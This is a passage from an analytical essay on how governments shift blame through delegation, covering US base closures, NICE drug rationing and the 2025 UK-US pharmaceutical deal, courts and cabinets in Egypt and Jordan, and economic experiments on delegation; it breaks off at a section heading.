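In 1995 the Air Force had five large repair depots, most of them running at about half their capacity. It proposed to shrink all five and close none. GAO objected that this might not be cost-effective and would not solve the excess capacity. The commission decided instead to close the two depots rated least efficient, at McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento, California, and Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio, Texas. McClellan had about 11,000 jobs and Kelly about 16,000. Both were in states with many electoral votes, and President Bill Clinton was up for re-election the next year.

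No president had ever rejected a list. Clinton approved this one on 13 July 1995, the same day he called the commission's treatment of the two states "an outrage". But he also announced that private contractors could take over the depots' work on the same sites, a plan known as privatisation in place. Clinton (1995), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Report of the Defense Base Closure*, relied on a letter from the commission's chairman, Alan Dixon, agreeing that the Pentagon could do this. Clinton called the agreement "an integral part of the report" and said he would consider any later restriction by Congress on privatisation a breach of the base closure law.

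The plan undid much of the commission's decision, at least for a while. Clinton's press secretary said McClellan would keep 8,700 civilian defence jobs until 2001, as many as under the Pentagon plan that the commission had rejected (McCurry, 1995, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*). In October, Clinton promised workers at Kelly that the base would keep its jobs for five more years, and more than two thirds of them even after eight (Clinton, 1995, *Remarks to the Community at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio*).

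Republicans accused Clinton of buying votes. The members of Congress who represented the other three depots were angriest, because they had expected the work to move to their districts. The commission had closed two depots because five were too many, and critics also argued that keeping the work in Sacramento and San Antonio would leave the remaining three as underused as before.

Clinton (1995), in *Remarks on Welfare Reform and an Exchange With Reporters*, called the charge "absolutely false", noting that the law required the commission to consider economic effects. California had 15% of the country's military personnel but had taken 52% of the direct job losses in the first three rounds, and it stood to take almost half of those in the next. At Kelly, 60% of the workers were Hispanic, and he feared that closing the depot would wipe out much of San Antonio's Hispanic middle class. He said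 the Pentagon's own plan would have saved nearly as much money with less harm.

Much of this defence holds up. The Pentagon had opposed both closures before the White House became involved, and Dixon confirmed that the commission's decision allowed privatisation. The commission had recommended similar plans for naval centres in Indianapolis and Louisville. The economic argument was weaker. Reporters told McCurry that Dixon had said at least two states had lost more jobs per head than California, and that regional economists at the Federal Reserve thought Sacramento and San Antonio were growing fast enough to absorb the losses. When asked about the politics, McCurry said it would be "disingenuous" to deny that concern about political fallout had played some part.

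Clinton might have done the same thing whether he cared only about jobs or only about votes, so his method is easier to judge than his motive. The law let him accept the list or send it back, and he disliked both choices. McCurry said that returning it would have jeopardised the whole process, and that the commission would probably have changed nothing. So Clinton denounced the closures but let the list go through, roughly as members of Congress had been doing. Unlike them, he controlled the department that would carry out the closures, and he in effect attached a condition to a list that he was supposed to accept or return as it stood. Two years later, in *Remarks on Arrival in Sacramento, California*, Clinton (1997) said he had approved McClellan's closure only after he was convinced that privatisation was feasible.

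The dispute resumed in 1998, when members of Congress obtained a memo by Whitten Peters, the acting Air Force secretary. Peters wrote that John Podesta, the deputy White House chief of staff, wanted the Pentagon to encourage Lockheed Martin to bid for McClellan's work and keep it in Sacramento. Armey called for both men to resign (Government Executive, 1998). Cohen, by then Secretary of Defense, set up an independent authority to review the bidding, and Peters withdrew from the decision.

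### Why Congress stopped authorising rounds

Cohen asked for two more rounds in 1997, but a Senate committee rejected the idea on a tied vote. The memo came out just as he was trying again. The Congressional Research Service (2000) listed Clinton's "intervention" among the reasons members of Congress gave for refusing, along with opposition from communities that might lose a base.

The first reason was also convenient for the Depot Caucus, which led the resistance. Its members, about fifty in all, had depots, shipyards or laboratories in their districts, so they would have had cause to oppose a new round even if Clinton had left the list alone. His conduct let them oppose it in the name of fairness. Still, some of the distrust seems to have been real. Congress authorised the next round in 2001, the year Clinton left office, although many of the same members still had bases to protect.

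That round, in 2005, gave them a better reason to refuse. Earlier commissions worked while the armed forces were shrinking, and their main aim was to save money. In 2005 military budgets were rising, and the Pentagon used the round to reorganise itself. It moved units home from Europe and Korea, merged training and medical centres and planned to relocate about 125,000 people. Costs grew from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) traced 72% of the increase to 14 of the 182 recommendations. Most of the increase went on construction. Expected savings over twenty years fell from $36 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2009).

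The all-or-nothing vote was partly responsible. To get unneeded bases closed, members had given up the power to remove a base from the list, but this also left them unable to remove an expensive building project. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* quotes a Pentagon official, Lucian Niemeyer, who later admitted that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its facilities and that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the costs.

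The Pentagon requested a new round in every budget from fiscal year 2013 to 2018. It promised to focus on savings this time and offered to limit the recommendations that would take too long to pay off. Congress refused each request, and its yearly defence laws regularly barred the Pentagon from spending on one. The Pentagon estimated in 2017 that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to rely on, which gave members of Congress another reason to refuse.

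Blame avoidance also helps explain the refusals. A commission protects members from blame for closing a particular base, but not from blame for creating the commission. That vote comes before anyone knows which bases are in danger, when every town with a base has something to fear. In 1998 opponents warned that an early start would only spread "panic". Once the list is out, most towns and their representatives can relax. Members therefore find it easier to let a list stand than to ask for one, and the weak savings of the 2005 round made the risk of asking harder to justify.

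In 2018 Congress created a way to close bases without a commission. A governor may now ask the Pentagon to close a base in their state if local governments support the closure and there is a plan for reusing the land. This puts a politician's name on the request, which the commissions had avoided. By April 2019 no governor had made such a request.

The Pentagon has also stopped asking for new rounds of closures. As of May 2025, it had made no request since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). In a briefing to Congress in January 2025, the armed services described plans to demolish or merge surplus buildings within their existing programmes. The Army reported about two million square feet of excess space and a shortage of roughly the same size, often in different places.

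## NICE and the medicines the NHS will not buy

Unlike a base closure commission, which writes one list and disbands, a public health service has to turn people down all year round, and some of them will die sooner as a result. England's National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes, and ministers set its budget in advance, so the money for a new cancer drug usually has to come out of something else. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body sponsored by the health department, judges which new medicines are worth the money. The NHS has to pay for any medicine NICE recommends, normally within three months. Few patients will get a medicine NICE rejects unless they pay for it themselves.

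NICE rejects fewer medicines outright than its reputation suggests. It evaluates about 70 a year and approves 91% of them, leaving about six refusals (NICE, 2025). Many manufacturers get approval by agreeing to a confidential discount.

### The price of a year in good health

NICE measures a medicine's health benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in a state that people rate as 60% as good counts as 0.6 QALYs.

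Suppose patients with some illness live for two years on the usual treatment, with a quality of life of 0.6. That gives them 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 QALYs. On a new drug they live for two and a half years with a quality of life of 0.68, which is 1.7 QALYs. The drug adds half a QALY. If it costs £16,000 more than the usual treatment, each extra QALY costs 16,000 ÷ 0.5 = £32,000.

NICE compares this figure with a threshold, which from 2004 until April 2026 was a range of £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine was supposed to come in below £20,000. Between the two figures, NICE's committees also considered factors such as how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. Above £30,000, a medicine did not count as cost-effective. The drug in the example would have failed unless its manufacturer took £1,000 off the price. The range is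 now £25,000 to £35,000, so the drug could pass at its original price, or even at £17,500.

The threshold protects other NHS patients, who don't appear in the appraisal. In its impact assessments, the health department estimates that producing a QALY elsewhere in the NHS costs £15,000. At that rate, £16,000 spent on existing services would produce slightly more than one QALY, about twice what the drug delivers. But nobody can identify the patients who would have received that care, including the patients themselves, so they can't complain to a minister.

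### Why ministers created NICE

Tony Blair's Labour government set up NICE in 1999. The government's public reason was to make access to drugs fairer between areas. Local health authorities had been deciding which drugs to buy, so one patient might get a drug while a neighbour across the boundary did not. Newspapers called this the postcode lottery. Expertise was another obvious reason, since few ministers can judge a cancer trial.

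The evidence that ministers also wanted someone else to do the refusing is circumstantial, because they did not announce that motive. The legal scholar Keith Syrett, in *A Technocratic Fix to the "Legitimacy Problem"?* (2003), interprets NICE as an attempt to make rationing acceptable by presenting it as a matter for scientific experts. When the impotence drug Viagra went on sale in 1998, while officials were still preparing for NICE's launch, the health secretary, Frank Dobson, restricted who could have it on the NHS. The manufacturer sued, and in 1999 the High Court ruled that his first instructions to doctors had been unlawful. Ministers had announced NICE in December 1997, so Viagra cannot have given them the idea, but the dispute cannot have made them any keener to take such decisions themselves.

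In the autumn of 1999 NICE advised against its first drug, a flu treatment called Relenza. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, was furious and hinted that it might take its business abroad. The government could reply that independent experts had found the evidence too thin, and it let the advice stand. (NICE approved Relenza for high-risk patients a year later, when it had more data.)

The history of the threshold also fits the blame-avoidance account. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE started work without an explicit threshold. The range it adopted in 2004 reflected what its committees had already been approving. A minister who picked £30,000 would have had to defend it as the price of a year of life. No minister picked it, and for 26 years no government changed the figures NICE used. Health secretaries had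 a say in which drugs NICE examined, but they had no legal power over the threshold. This arrangement would suit a minister who wanted cover, but it would equally suit one who trusted the economists.

### Herceptin, 2005–2006

In May 2005 researchers reported that the drug Herceptin roughly halved the risk of early breast cancer coming back in women whose tumours produced too much of the protein HER2. A year's treatment cost more than £20,000. Roche, the manufacturer, was licensed to sell Herceptin only for advanced cancer, and NICE did not normally appraise a use before it was licensed. Primary care trusts, the local bodies that bought care for the NHS at the time, therefore had to decide for themselves whether to pay for it, and many refused.

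The women who were refused Herceptin went to the newspapers and the courts. In October Patricia Hewitt, the health secretary, told trusts not to refuse the drug solely because of its cost. The next month a trust in Stoke-on-Trent refused it to Elaine Barber, a mother of four. Hewitt asked the trust to explain its decision, and the trust reversed it within days.

Another patient, Ann Marie Rogers, sued her trust in Swindon, which paid for unlicensed drugs only in exceptional cases. In April 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled in her favour. The trust had the money and, after Hewitt's instruction, did not cite cost as a reason to refuse. The judges concluded that this left it no rational way to choose between one eligible woman and another. They accepted that a trust might lawfully have refused if it had openly weighed the cost against other needs, so Hewitt's attempt to calm the public had deprived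 the trust of its best argument.

Roche obtained its licence in May, and that summer NICE recommended Herceptin, at an estimated cost of around £18,000 per QALY. Hewitt had therefore stepped in before NICE reached a decision, rather than overruling it, and the trusts refusing the drug in the meantime had little public standing. The case still shows how quickly a minister can give up her distance from a decision when the public knows the patient's name and face. In *How Much Will Herceptin Really Cost?* (2006), Ann Barrett and colleagues, from a hospital in Norwich, worked out which other cancer treatments they would have to give up to pay for the drug, but the patients who stood to lose those treatments did not appear in the newspapers.

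### The Cancer Drugs Fund

The next big dispute did involve a refusal by NICE. In 2008 it provisionally rejected Sutent, a drug for advanced kidney cancer, and patients protested. Early in 2009 NICE began giving extra weight to drugs that lengthen the lives of people close to death. In practice this let it accept about £50,000 per QALY for such drugs, and it approved Sutent. The protesters included Clive Stone, a kidney cancer patient from David Cameron's constituency. Cameron was then leader of the opposition, and before the 2010 election his party promised a fund for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down or not yet appraised. Cameron later credited Stone with inspiring the fund.

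As prime minister, Cameron gave the Cancer Drugs Fund £50 million from October 2010 and £200 million a year from April 2011. NICE kept rejecting drugs by its usual criteria, and the fund paid for many of them anyway. Cameron could take the credit when patients got a drug, while NICE was still blamed for refusing it. The fund covered only cancer, so a patient who needed an equally expensive drug for heart failure had no similar way around a NICE rejection.

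The fund's costs rose from £175 million in 2012–13 to £416 million in 2014–15. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in 2015 that the fund had spent £968 million on about 74,000 patients. It also found that the health department and the NHS lacked the data to tell whether those patients had lived any longer.

Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Do Patient Access Schemes for High-Cost Cancer Drugs Deliver Value to Society?*, looked instead at the trials behind the 47 uses of drugs on the fund's list in January 2015. Trials had found a statistically significant gain in survival for only 18 of them, and the median gain among those was 3.1 months. Trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug, which can hide a benefit, so some of the other 29 may also have lengthened lives, but nobody could show this even after more than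 £1 billion of spending.

In 2015 NHS officials began removing drugs from the Cancer Drugs Fund's list to control the cost, so they were again refusing cancer patients, this time without NICE to take the blame. Cameron's government had bypassed NICE for five years but found that it still needed someone to refuse drugs, and in 2016 it put NICE in charge of what the fund would pay for. The fund now covers promising drugs for a limited period while better evidence is collected.

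These disputes were exceptions. NICE turned down other drugs without a health secretary stepping in, including some for patients who were easy to sympathise with too. For two years it refused to recommend Enhertu, a treatment for another group of breast cancer patients, because of its price.

### The demand from Washington

Ministers found it harder to leave a foreign government's demand to NICE. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the £64bn pharma deal that could cost more lives than Covid* (2026) reports that early in 2025 Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, warned the health secretary, Wes Streeting, that President Trump thought Britain treated American drug companies badly and wanted to impose tariffs. Trump argued that high American prices paid for the development of drugs that other rich countries bought cheaply. In one week in September, MSD scrapped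 a £1 billion research centre in London, AstraZeneca paused a £200 million project in Cambridge and Eli Lilly postponed a planned laboratory.

The two governments announced a deal on 1 December 2025. Its text, USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), commits Britain to paying 25% more for new medicines and to raising NICE's threshold to £25,000–£35,000. Britain also promised to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to 0.6% by 2036, and to limit the rebates companies pay to the NHS. Britain may not recover the money through bigger discounts or tighter limits on who gets the drugs. In return, the United States will put no tariffs on British medicines until 19 January 2029, the day before Trump's term ends, provided the main British companies keep to their own agreements with Washington. Either side can end the arrangement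 with six months' notice.

British ministers had promised something they had no power to do. Only NICE's board could change the threshold, and only for reasons related to health and social care, which do not include tariffs. In Schelling's terms, the ministers' hands were tied, which might have helped them in the negotiation. But they could give themselves the power by issuing regulations under an existing law, and the Americans could presumably see that.

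Ministers also faced a different kind of blame than in the earlier disputes. When NICE refuses a drug, a minister can say that the experts decided. If tariffs had closed a factory, voters would have blamed the government, because trade is its job, and ministers could not have pointed to NICE. A special fund or an exception for one patient would not have satisfied the Americans, who wanted the rule itself changed.

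The government opened a consultation on the new power eight days after announcing the deal. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses, many warning of political interference. About three quarters opposed letting NICE change its methods on a minister's orders without consulting anyone. Most businesses that replied objected to limiting the power to the threshold, and supporters of a wider power thought it would make Britain a more attractive market. The government went ahead with the narrower version. The regulations were due to take effect on 24 March 2026, and NICE adopted the new threshold in April.

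Ministers can now raise or lower the threshold, but they still cannot tell NICE what to conclude about a particular drug. They keep much of their political cover because NICE still issues the refusals. But they have less than before, because a patient whose drug costs £36,000 per QALY can now ask the health secretary to raise the threshold, and so can the manufacturer. The health minister Gillian Merron seemed aware of this in *Prescription Drugs* (Merron, 2026), where she promised a "high bar" for any further change.

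### The case for the deal and the case against

The government defends the new power on democratic grounds. It argues that how much of the health budget should go to new medicines is a question of public policy, and that elected ministers should weigh it against jobs, investment and trade. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive, agreed in a NICE statement (2025) that government should decide how much the country spends on health. The argument has some merit, since nobody elected NICE's board to set trade policy. But ministers had left the threshold alone for a quarter of a century, and the argument would be more convincing if they had made it before the American demand.

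Health economists object mainly to what the NHS will have to give up. NICE expects the higher threshold to bring only three to five more approvals a year. Most of the extra money would go on higher prices for drugs that the NHS would have bought anyway, because companies tend to charge as much as the threshold allows. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, published by Cross, Claxton and Hill in the medical journal *BMJ* in July 2026, estimates that the deal will cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. Using past data on how death rates respond to NHS spending, it estimates that this will cause 229,000 extra deaths unless the NHS gets more money to cover it. The government says the deal will cost about £1 billion over three years. It disputes the assumptions behind an earlier version of the estimate and says that front-line services will not lose money.

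A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, points out that Cross and colleagues counted the harm from the spending but gave no value to the health gains from the new drugs. It argues that NICE's high approval rate leaves out drugs that companies submit late or never submit, which are the ones the deal might bring to Britain. To show how easily the method produces alarming totals, it applies the same method to the recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. As a benefit of the deal, it cites the £300 million of investment in Britain that AstraZeneca announced in April 2026, which the company's chief executive attributed to the new pricing.

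The reply gives good reasons to distrust the figure of 229,000. It is less effective against the underlying objection, because money spent on a higher price for the same drug still has to come from somewhere. Britain may also have gained less than it expected, because Cross and colleagues say that a US Supreme Court ruling later cut the threatened tariffs from 100% to 10%.

The government has refused to publish its impact assessment of the deal, citing relations with the United States and the drug industry. On 15 September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate the deal (pharmaphorum, *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, 2026; Bone, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*, 2026). Secrecy makes political sense here, as it did with asbestos in Twight's account, because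 it helps hide what other patients lose.

The people who gain are easier to identify. NICE finally approved Enhertu in the same week as the committee chairs' letter. In November the industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Two campaign groups are trying to overturn the regulations in court. Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026) announced on 3 June that they had filed their case and were waiting for permission to proceed. There appears to have been no ruling since.

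## Courts and cabinets as cover in Egypt and Jordan

British voters can remove ministers they blame, but Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president from 1981 to 2011, faced no such risk because his party could not lose the elections it held. It isn't obvious why a ruler like him would want political cover, or why anyone would believe that others had made the decisions when he so clearly held the power.

Autocrats can still lose office, though. Regime insiders overthrow most of those who fall, and popular uprisings remove others. Williamson (2024), in the introduction to *The King Can Do No Wrong*, argues that the danger of an uprising gives autocrats a strong reason to care about blame. Protesting against a dictator is dangerous, so people need to believe that many others will join them. Suppose a march against the president is safe only if 100,000 people turn up. If 150,000 people are angry and all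 of them blame the president, they can march safely. If half of them blame the prime minister instead, only 75,000 are left, which is too few to march safely.

Autocrats may also need cover with their own supporters. The officers who seized power in Egypt in 1952, led by Gamal Abdel Nasser, had promised to redistribute the country's wealth. Any successor who took back what Nasser had given would disappoint the people the regime claimed to serve.

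### Why Sadat set up an independent court

Nasser's supporters beat up the head of the administrative courts, which hear citizens' complaints against officials, and forced him to resign. In 1969 Nasser dismissed many judges in what Egyptians remember as the "massacre of the judiciary", as Brown recounts in *A Constitutional Court in an Unconstitutional Setting*. He then created a Supreme Court by decree and filled it with his own appointees.

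Ten years later his successor, Anwar Sadat, set up a Supreme Constitutional Court with the power to strike down laws and almost complete independence from the government. Moustafa (2007), in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power*, argues that Sadat did this mainly to attract investment. Nasser had nationalised much of the private sector, and Egyptians responded by sending about $2 billion a year abroad, roughly three and a half times what domestic sources were investing. Sadat spent most of the 1970s trying to bring this money back and attract foreign investment. Investors feared more seizures, and an independent court, like an independent central bank, made the government's promises more credible.

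Sadat also wanted to catch officials who stole from the state or preyed on citizens. The government had found this hard without strong administrative courts, so he restored some of their independence as well. He wanted to distinguish himself from Nasser too, and described Egypt as a "state of institutions".

Moustafa includes blame among the general problems of authoritarian rule, because a group that holds all the power can't easily pass responsibility for an unpopular policy to anyone else. Courts sometimes solve this problem, but there is little sign that Sadat was thinking of it. Moustafa's earlier article, *Law versus the State* (2003), also treats the promise to investors as the chief motive. The court provided the most cover for an economic programme that began only in 1991, twelve years after the court's creation and ten years after Sadat's death. Egypt's rulers seem to have created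 the court for investors and learned later that it also helped them avoid blame.

### Rulings on rents, factories and elections

The 1991 programme aimed to sell state companies and free the economy from many of Nasser's controls. Poorer Egyptians who depended on those controls resisted it bitterly, as did people who still believed in Nasser's socialism. The court helped the government with dozens of rulings on privatisation, housing and labour law.

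Suppose a family pays a rent that Nasser's laws froze decades ago. If the government abolishes the freeze, the family can blame the government for breaking an old promise. But if judges find that the freeze violates the landlord's constitutional right to property, a minister can say that he has to obey the law. According to Moustafa, the government presented such changes this way. The excuse was believable partly because the court was independent and had ruled against the government on other matters.

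Some of those rulings were expensive. Sadat's government had passed laws that spared the state from paying full compensation for property Nasser had taken, and the court struck them down. The rulings went well beyond what the regime had intended when it created the court, but the regime tolerated them, perhaps because they reassured the investors it was trying to attract.

The court also restored political rights to opposition activists and struck down electoral laws that favoured the ruling party. After one such ruling in 1990, Mubarak had to dissolve parliament and hold new elections. In the 1990s the judges gave the press and associations more freedom, sometimes by citing human rights treaties that the government had signed for show. Opposition parties, lawyers' associations and human rights groups brought many of the cases and defended the court when the government attacked it.

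The judges upheld the emergency security courts, where defendants had fewer rights, and put off deciding whether the government could try civilians in military courts. Moustafa thinks they avoided confronting the government on these subjects because they expected to lose. The government could therefore send the opponents it feared most to other courts, which was in effect an override. Moustafa argues that the government tolerated the court's independence largely because it had this alternative.

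### How Mubarak brought the court under control

By the late 1990s the government worried about what the opposition was achieving through the court. In 2000 the court struck down a restrictive law on associations and ruled that judges had to supervise voting in elections.

The law had always let the president choose the chief justice, but by custom he chose one of the court's senior members. In 2001 Mubarak instead appointed Fathi Naguib, an outsider who had been a senior official in the justice ministry. Several new justices soon joined the court. In 2007 Mubarak's government amended the constitution to remove the requirement for a judge at every ballot box. In 2009 he appointed Farouk Sultan, who had spent much of his career in military and state security courts, as chief justice. Critics suspected that Mubarak wanted an ally in place before the presidential election due in 2011.

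Mubarak could do much of this without abolishing the court or openly defying it, because the appointment power had been a weak point in its independence from the start. The government also pressured the groups that supported the court, and they could not stop it.

For about two decades, Egypt's rulers had accepted the court's refusals on economic policy, including some that cost them money. They ended its independence when the opposition was using it to weaken their hold on office. Moustafa argues that the court's political rulings had become too dangerous. The timing also fits another explanation, that by 2001 the judges had already undone many of the socialist policies and the government needed them less. Both may be true. The government's choice of targets favours Moustafa's explanation, because it went after human rights groups and the supervision of elections, which had little to do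 with economic policy.

Egypt's rulers had welcomed judges who helped them sell state companies, but later rulers were less tolerant of judges on economic policy too. After Mubarak's fall, the administrative courts became more willing to hear citizens' challenges to state contracts, which the courts saw as a safeguard against abuses in privatisation. In 2014 the interim president, Adly Mansour, who had led the constitutional court, issued a decree that severely restricted these challenges. The constitutional court upheld the decree almost ten years later, according to *A Ruling Ten Years in the Making*.

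### Why a king may find delegation safer

Williamson argues in his book that the public blames autocrats less when they share decisions with cabinets and parliaments that have real influence over policy. Announcing that a minister is in charge isn't enough. Sharing power is more credible, in his sense, the more it would hurt the ruler to force through what he wants.

A prime minister with enough power to take the blame may also have enough to win a following and replace the ruler. Williamson therefore expects autocrats to share more power when they fear the public and less when they fear their colleagues. He also expects them to delegate areas such as the economy, where the public is often unhappy, and to keep foreign policy and security, where a powerful minister would be more dangerous.

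Kings are better placed than presidents to hand over power and avoid blame. A king can give a prime minister more power at less risk, because an ambitious prime minister can hope to become president but can't become king without destroying the monarchy. People also expect a president to govern on their behalf, whereas the tradition of constitutional monarchy, which developed in Britain, holds ministers responsible for policy and treats the king as above it.

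The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit the argument well. Weekly protests in Jordan drew thousands of people, but most of them blamed the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. King Abdullah II dismissed the cabinet and promised reforms, and the protests faded within months. Mubarak also dismissed his cabinet, but the crowds kept demanding that he step down. As protesters saw it, "Ultimately in Egypt, the power lies with the president." By then Mubarak had spent a decade weakening the constitutional court, one of the few institutions that had shown it could overrule him. A stronger court probably would not have saved him, since much of the anger was about poverty, corruption and police violence.

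Across the region, protesters drove out several presidents but no kings. Bahrain was the only monarchy where much of the public turned against the ruler, and this came after he met demands for reform with harsh repression. Oil money helped some kings buy support, but Jordan and Morocco had no such wealth.

Williamson also tested the argument with data from many countries:

- Internet searches from dozens of countries suggest that people pay relatively more attention to an autocrat when he shares less power.
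- In surveys from dozens of authoritarian regimes in Asia and Africa, people who thought the economy was doing badly were much more likely to dislike the ruler if they also thought he made the decisions alone.
- During economic crises, autocrats who had shared power less credibly were more likely to face mass opposition, as Williamson (2024) summarises in *How Dictators Evade Blame*.
- In a survey experiment in Jordan, Morocco, Egypt and Tunisia, people had lower expectations that a monarch would govern and answer for the results. *The Royal Advantage in Power Sharing and Blame Shifting* (Williamson, 2024) reports this alongside global protest data in which monarchs faced less mass opposition than other autocrats when the public was dissatisfied.
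- In data going back to the 1800s, monarchies that concentrated power in the crown were more likely to fall.

Most of these results are correlations, and some could have other explanations. Someone who already dislikes a ruler may be quicker to say both that the economy is bad and that he decides everything. A ruler may also share power because he already feels secure, rather than becoming secure by sharing it. The survey experiment avoids these problems, but it covers only what people expect of kings and presidents, which is one step in the argument.

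### Appointed mayors in Russia

Russia provides a more precise test of which delegates take the blame. In the 2000s many Russian cities replaced elected mayors with officials appointed from above. Beazer and Reuter (2019), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied large cities between 2003 and 2012 and found that voters punished the ruling party more for a bad local economy where mayors were appointed than where they were elected.

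A simple theory of blame shifting would not predict this result, because both kinds of city had a mayor to blame and the party had more control over the appointed ones. But voters seem to have held the party responsible for the mayors it appointed, while an elected mayor had a separate claim to be in charge. Williamson thinks the study supports his argument, because it suggests that sharing power protects a ruler only when the other person has some independence. He also cites Bryn Rosenfeld, who found that Russians punished the ruling party more for poor performance in regions where it was more dominant.

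The study is a limited test of his theory because it measures votes for President Vladimir Putin's party rather than blame for Putin himself, who was for many years more popular than the party. The cities that lost their elections also weren't chosen at random. If the authorities abolished elections where they expected trouble, the party might have done worse in those cities anyway.

Williamson accepts that delegation may not help presidents much. In *Autocratic blame games*, he writes that the public is more likely to blame presidents and prime ministers "regardless of how they delegated". Presidents still try to avoid blame this way. After invading Ukraine in 2022, for example, Putin's government left much of the work of mobilising soldiers and reporting casualties to regional governors.

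### How much the Jordanian cabinet protects the king

On paper, Jordan's prime minister is more like an appointed Russian mayor than an elected Russian mayor. The king appoints and dismisses him and the other ministers at will, and chooses all 69 members of the Senate, according to DAWN's *Jordan’s 2024 Parliamentary Elections and the Growing Power of King Abdullah*. Abdullah had fourteen prime ministers in his first twenty-one years on the throne (Farkouh 2021, *Parliaments and Monarchies*), an average of one every eighteen months.

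Williamson nevertheless argues that the cabinet has real influence. He spent a year in Jordan and interviewed just over 100 politicians, officials, activists and journalists, including three former prime ministers and three former heads of the royal court. They described how ministers and members of parliament shaped decisions on taxes, the environment and religious affairs, and *The Jordanian Monarchy’s Strategic Blame Games* (Williamson, 2024) concludes that the results were not always what the king wanted. Former ministers have some reason to exaggerate their own importance. But senior insiders also indicated that the palace knew the king's reputation would suffer if he governed more directly, and this is stronger evidence because few politicians would boast of having been there to take the blame.

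King Abdullah has mostly shared power over economic and social policy and kept foreign affairs and security for himself. In April 2016 the government proposed constitutional amendments that would let him alone appoint the members of Jordan's constitutional court and the head of the paramilitary police. MERIP's *Jordan Drops the Pretense of Democratic Reform* (2016) says he already had these powers in practice. Mubarak divided power similarly in Egypt, but Abdullah secured control of the judges before they had caused him much trouble.

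*Power Sharing and Attributions across Jordan's Modern History* (Williamson, 2024) finds that Jordan's kings shared more power when they had more reason to fear discontent, and that people blamed them more when they made decisions directly. *Executive compliance with parliamentary powers under authoritarianism* (Shalaby and Williamson, 2023) examines questions that members of parliament put to the cabinet between 2010 and 2015. The cabinet was more likely to give the required answer in months with more protests, and when the question came from the only well-organised opposition group.

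It is harder to measure whether Jordanians truly excuse the king, because criticising him is dangerous. *How Jordan's Blame Games Influence Governance* (Williamson, 2024) describes how the authorities allow hundreds of protests a year and suppress very few, but single out people who publicly blame the king. People who blame the prime minister may therefore believe what they say or may just be cautious.

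Williamson used several methods to get around this problem. In interviews, even opposition activists often told him that the king was not mainly to blame. Surveys showed that people who saw the cabinet and parliament as important in making policy were more likely to support the monarchy. He also ran an experiment with Facebook advertisements, which estimated that the king was more popular than the prime minister and parliament. Unpopular decisions such as large tax rises also seemed to hurt him less than them (*How Jordanians Attribute Responsibility*, Williamson, 2024).

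Fear could still explain part of the last result, because people who lost faith in the king after a tax rise might have hidden it. But it doesn't explain as well why Jordanians blamed their kings more in periods of direct rule, when criticism was presumably no safer. That pattern is probably the best evidence that the cabinet's influence reduces the blame the king receives, and that his title alone does not protect him.

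When King Abdullah appointed Hani al-Mulki as prime minister in May 2016, Sowell (2016), in *A New Role for Jordan’s Parliament*, suggested that recent political changes could let the monarchy shift the burden of austerity to an elected government. Mulki was appointed rather than elected, but he took most of the blame for austerity in 2018. Crowds outside his office demanded his resignation and called him an enemy of God. He resigned on 4 June, and the king replaced him with the education minister, Omar Razzaz. On a few occasions protesters also held the king responsible, according to MEMRI, an organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media.

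Criticism of the king continued after Mulki resigned. MEMRI reports that social media users, small protest movements and even some members of parliament called for limits on the king's powers, and that more than 1,000 people signed a statement accusing him and his court of abusing those powers. These critics were a small minority, but a new prime minister could not satisfy them because they objected to the king's power to replace prime ministers at will.

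## Experiments on whether blame moves to the delegate

Most evidence from real governments, including Jordan's, doesn't show whether people blame a leader less because he delegated or for some other reason. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing people the same bad outcome and deciding at random whether a delegate had a part in it. But they have to use small sums of money or invented situations.

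Many of these experiments start from the dictator game, which economists use to study generosity. One player, the dictator, gets, say, $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Many dictators give something. To study blame, researchers let the dictator hand the decision to another player. The people who end up with less can then pay to have money taken away from the others. A purely selfish person would never pay for this, so the researchers treat the amount taken from each player as a measure of how responsible these people think that player is.

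### Hiring someone to be selfish

John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber ran an experiment without punishment in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010). Some dictators divided the money themselves, while others hired agents to do it. Agents earned more when more dictators hired them. Dictators could switch between rounds to an agent who gave less away, so they never had to tell anyone to be mean. Recipients got significantly less when agents divided the money.

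The usual explanation is that the dictators felt less responsible for a division someone else made, while the agents felt they were only doing what their clients wanted. Because the recipients couldn't retaliate, the experiment is more about the dictators' consciences than public anger. An official who would be ashamed to cut a disabled man's benefit might find it easier to appoint an assessor known to be strict.

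### Who pays for an unfair choice

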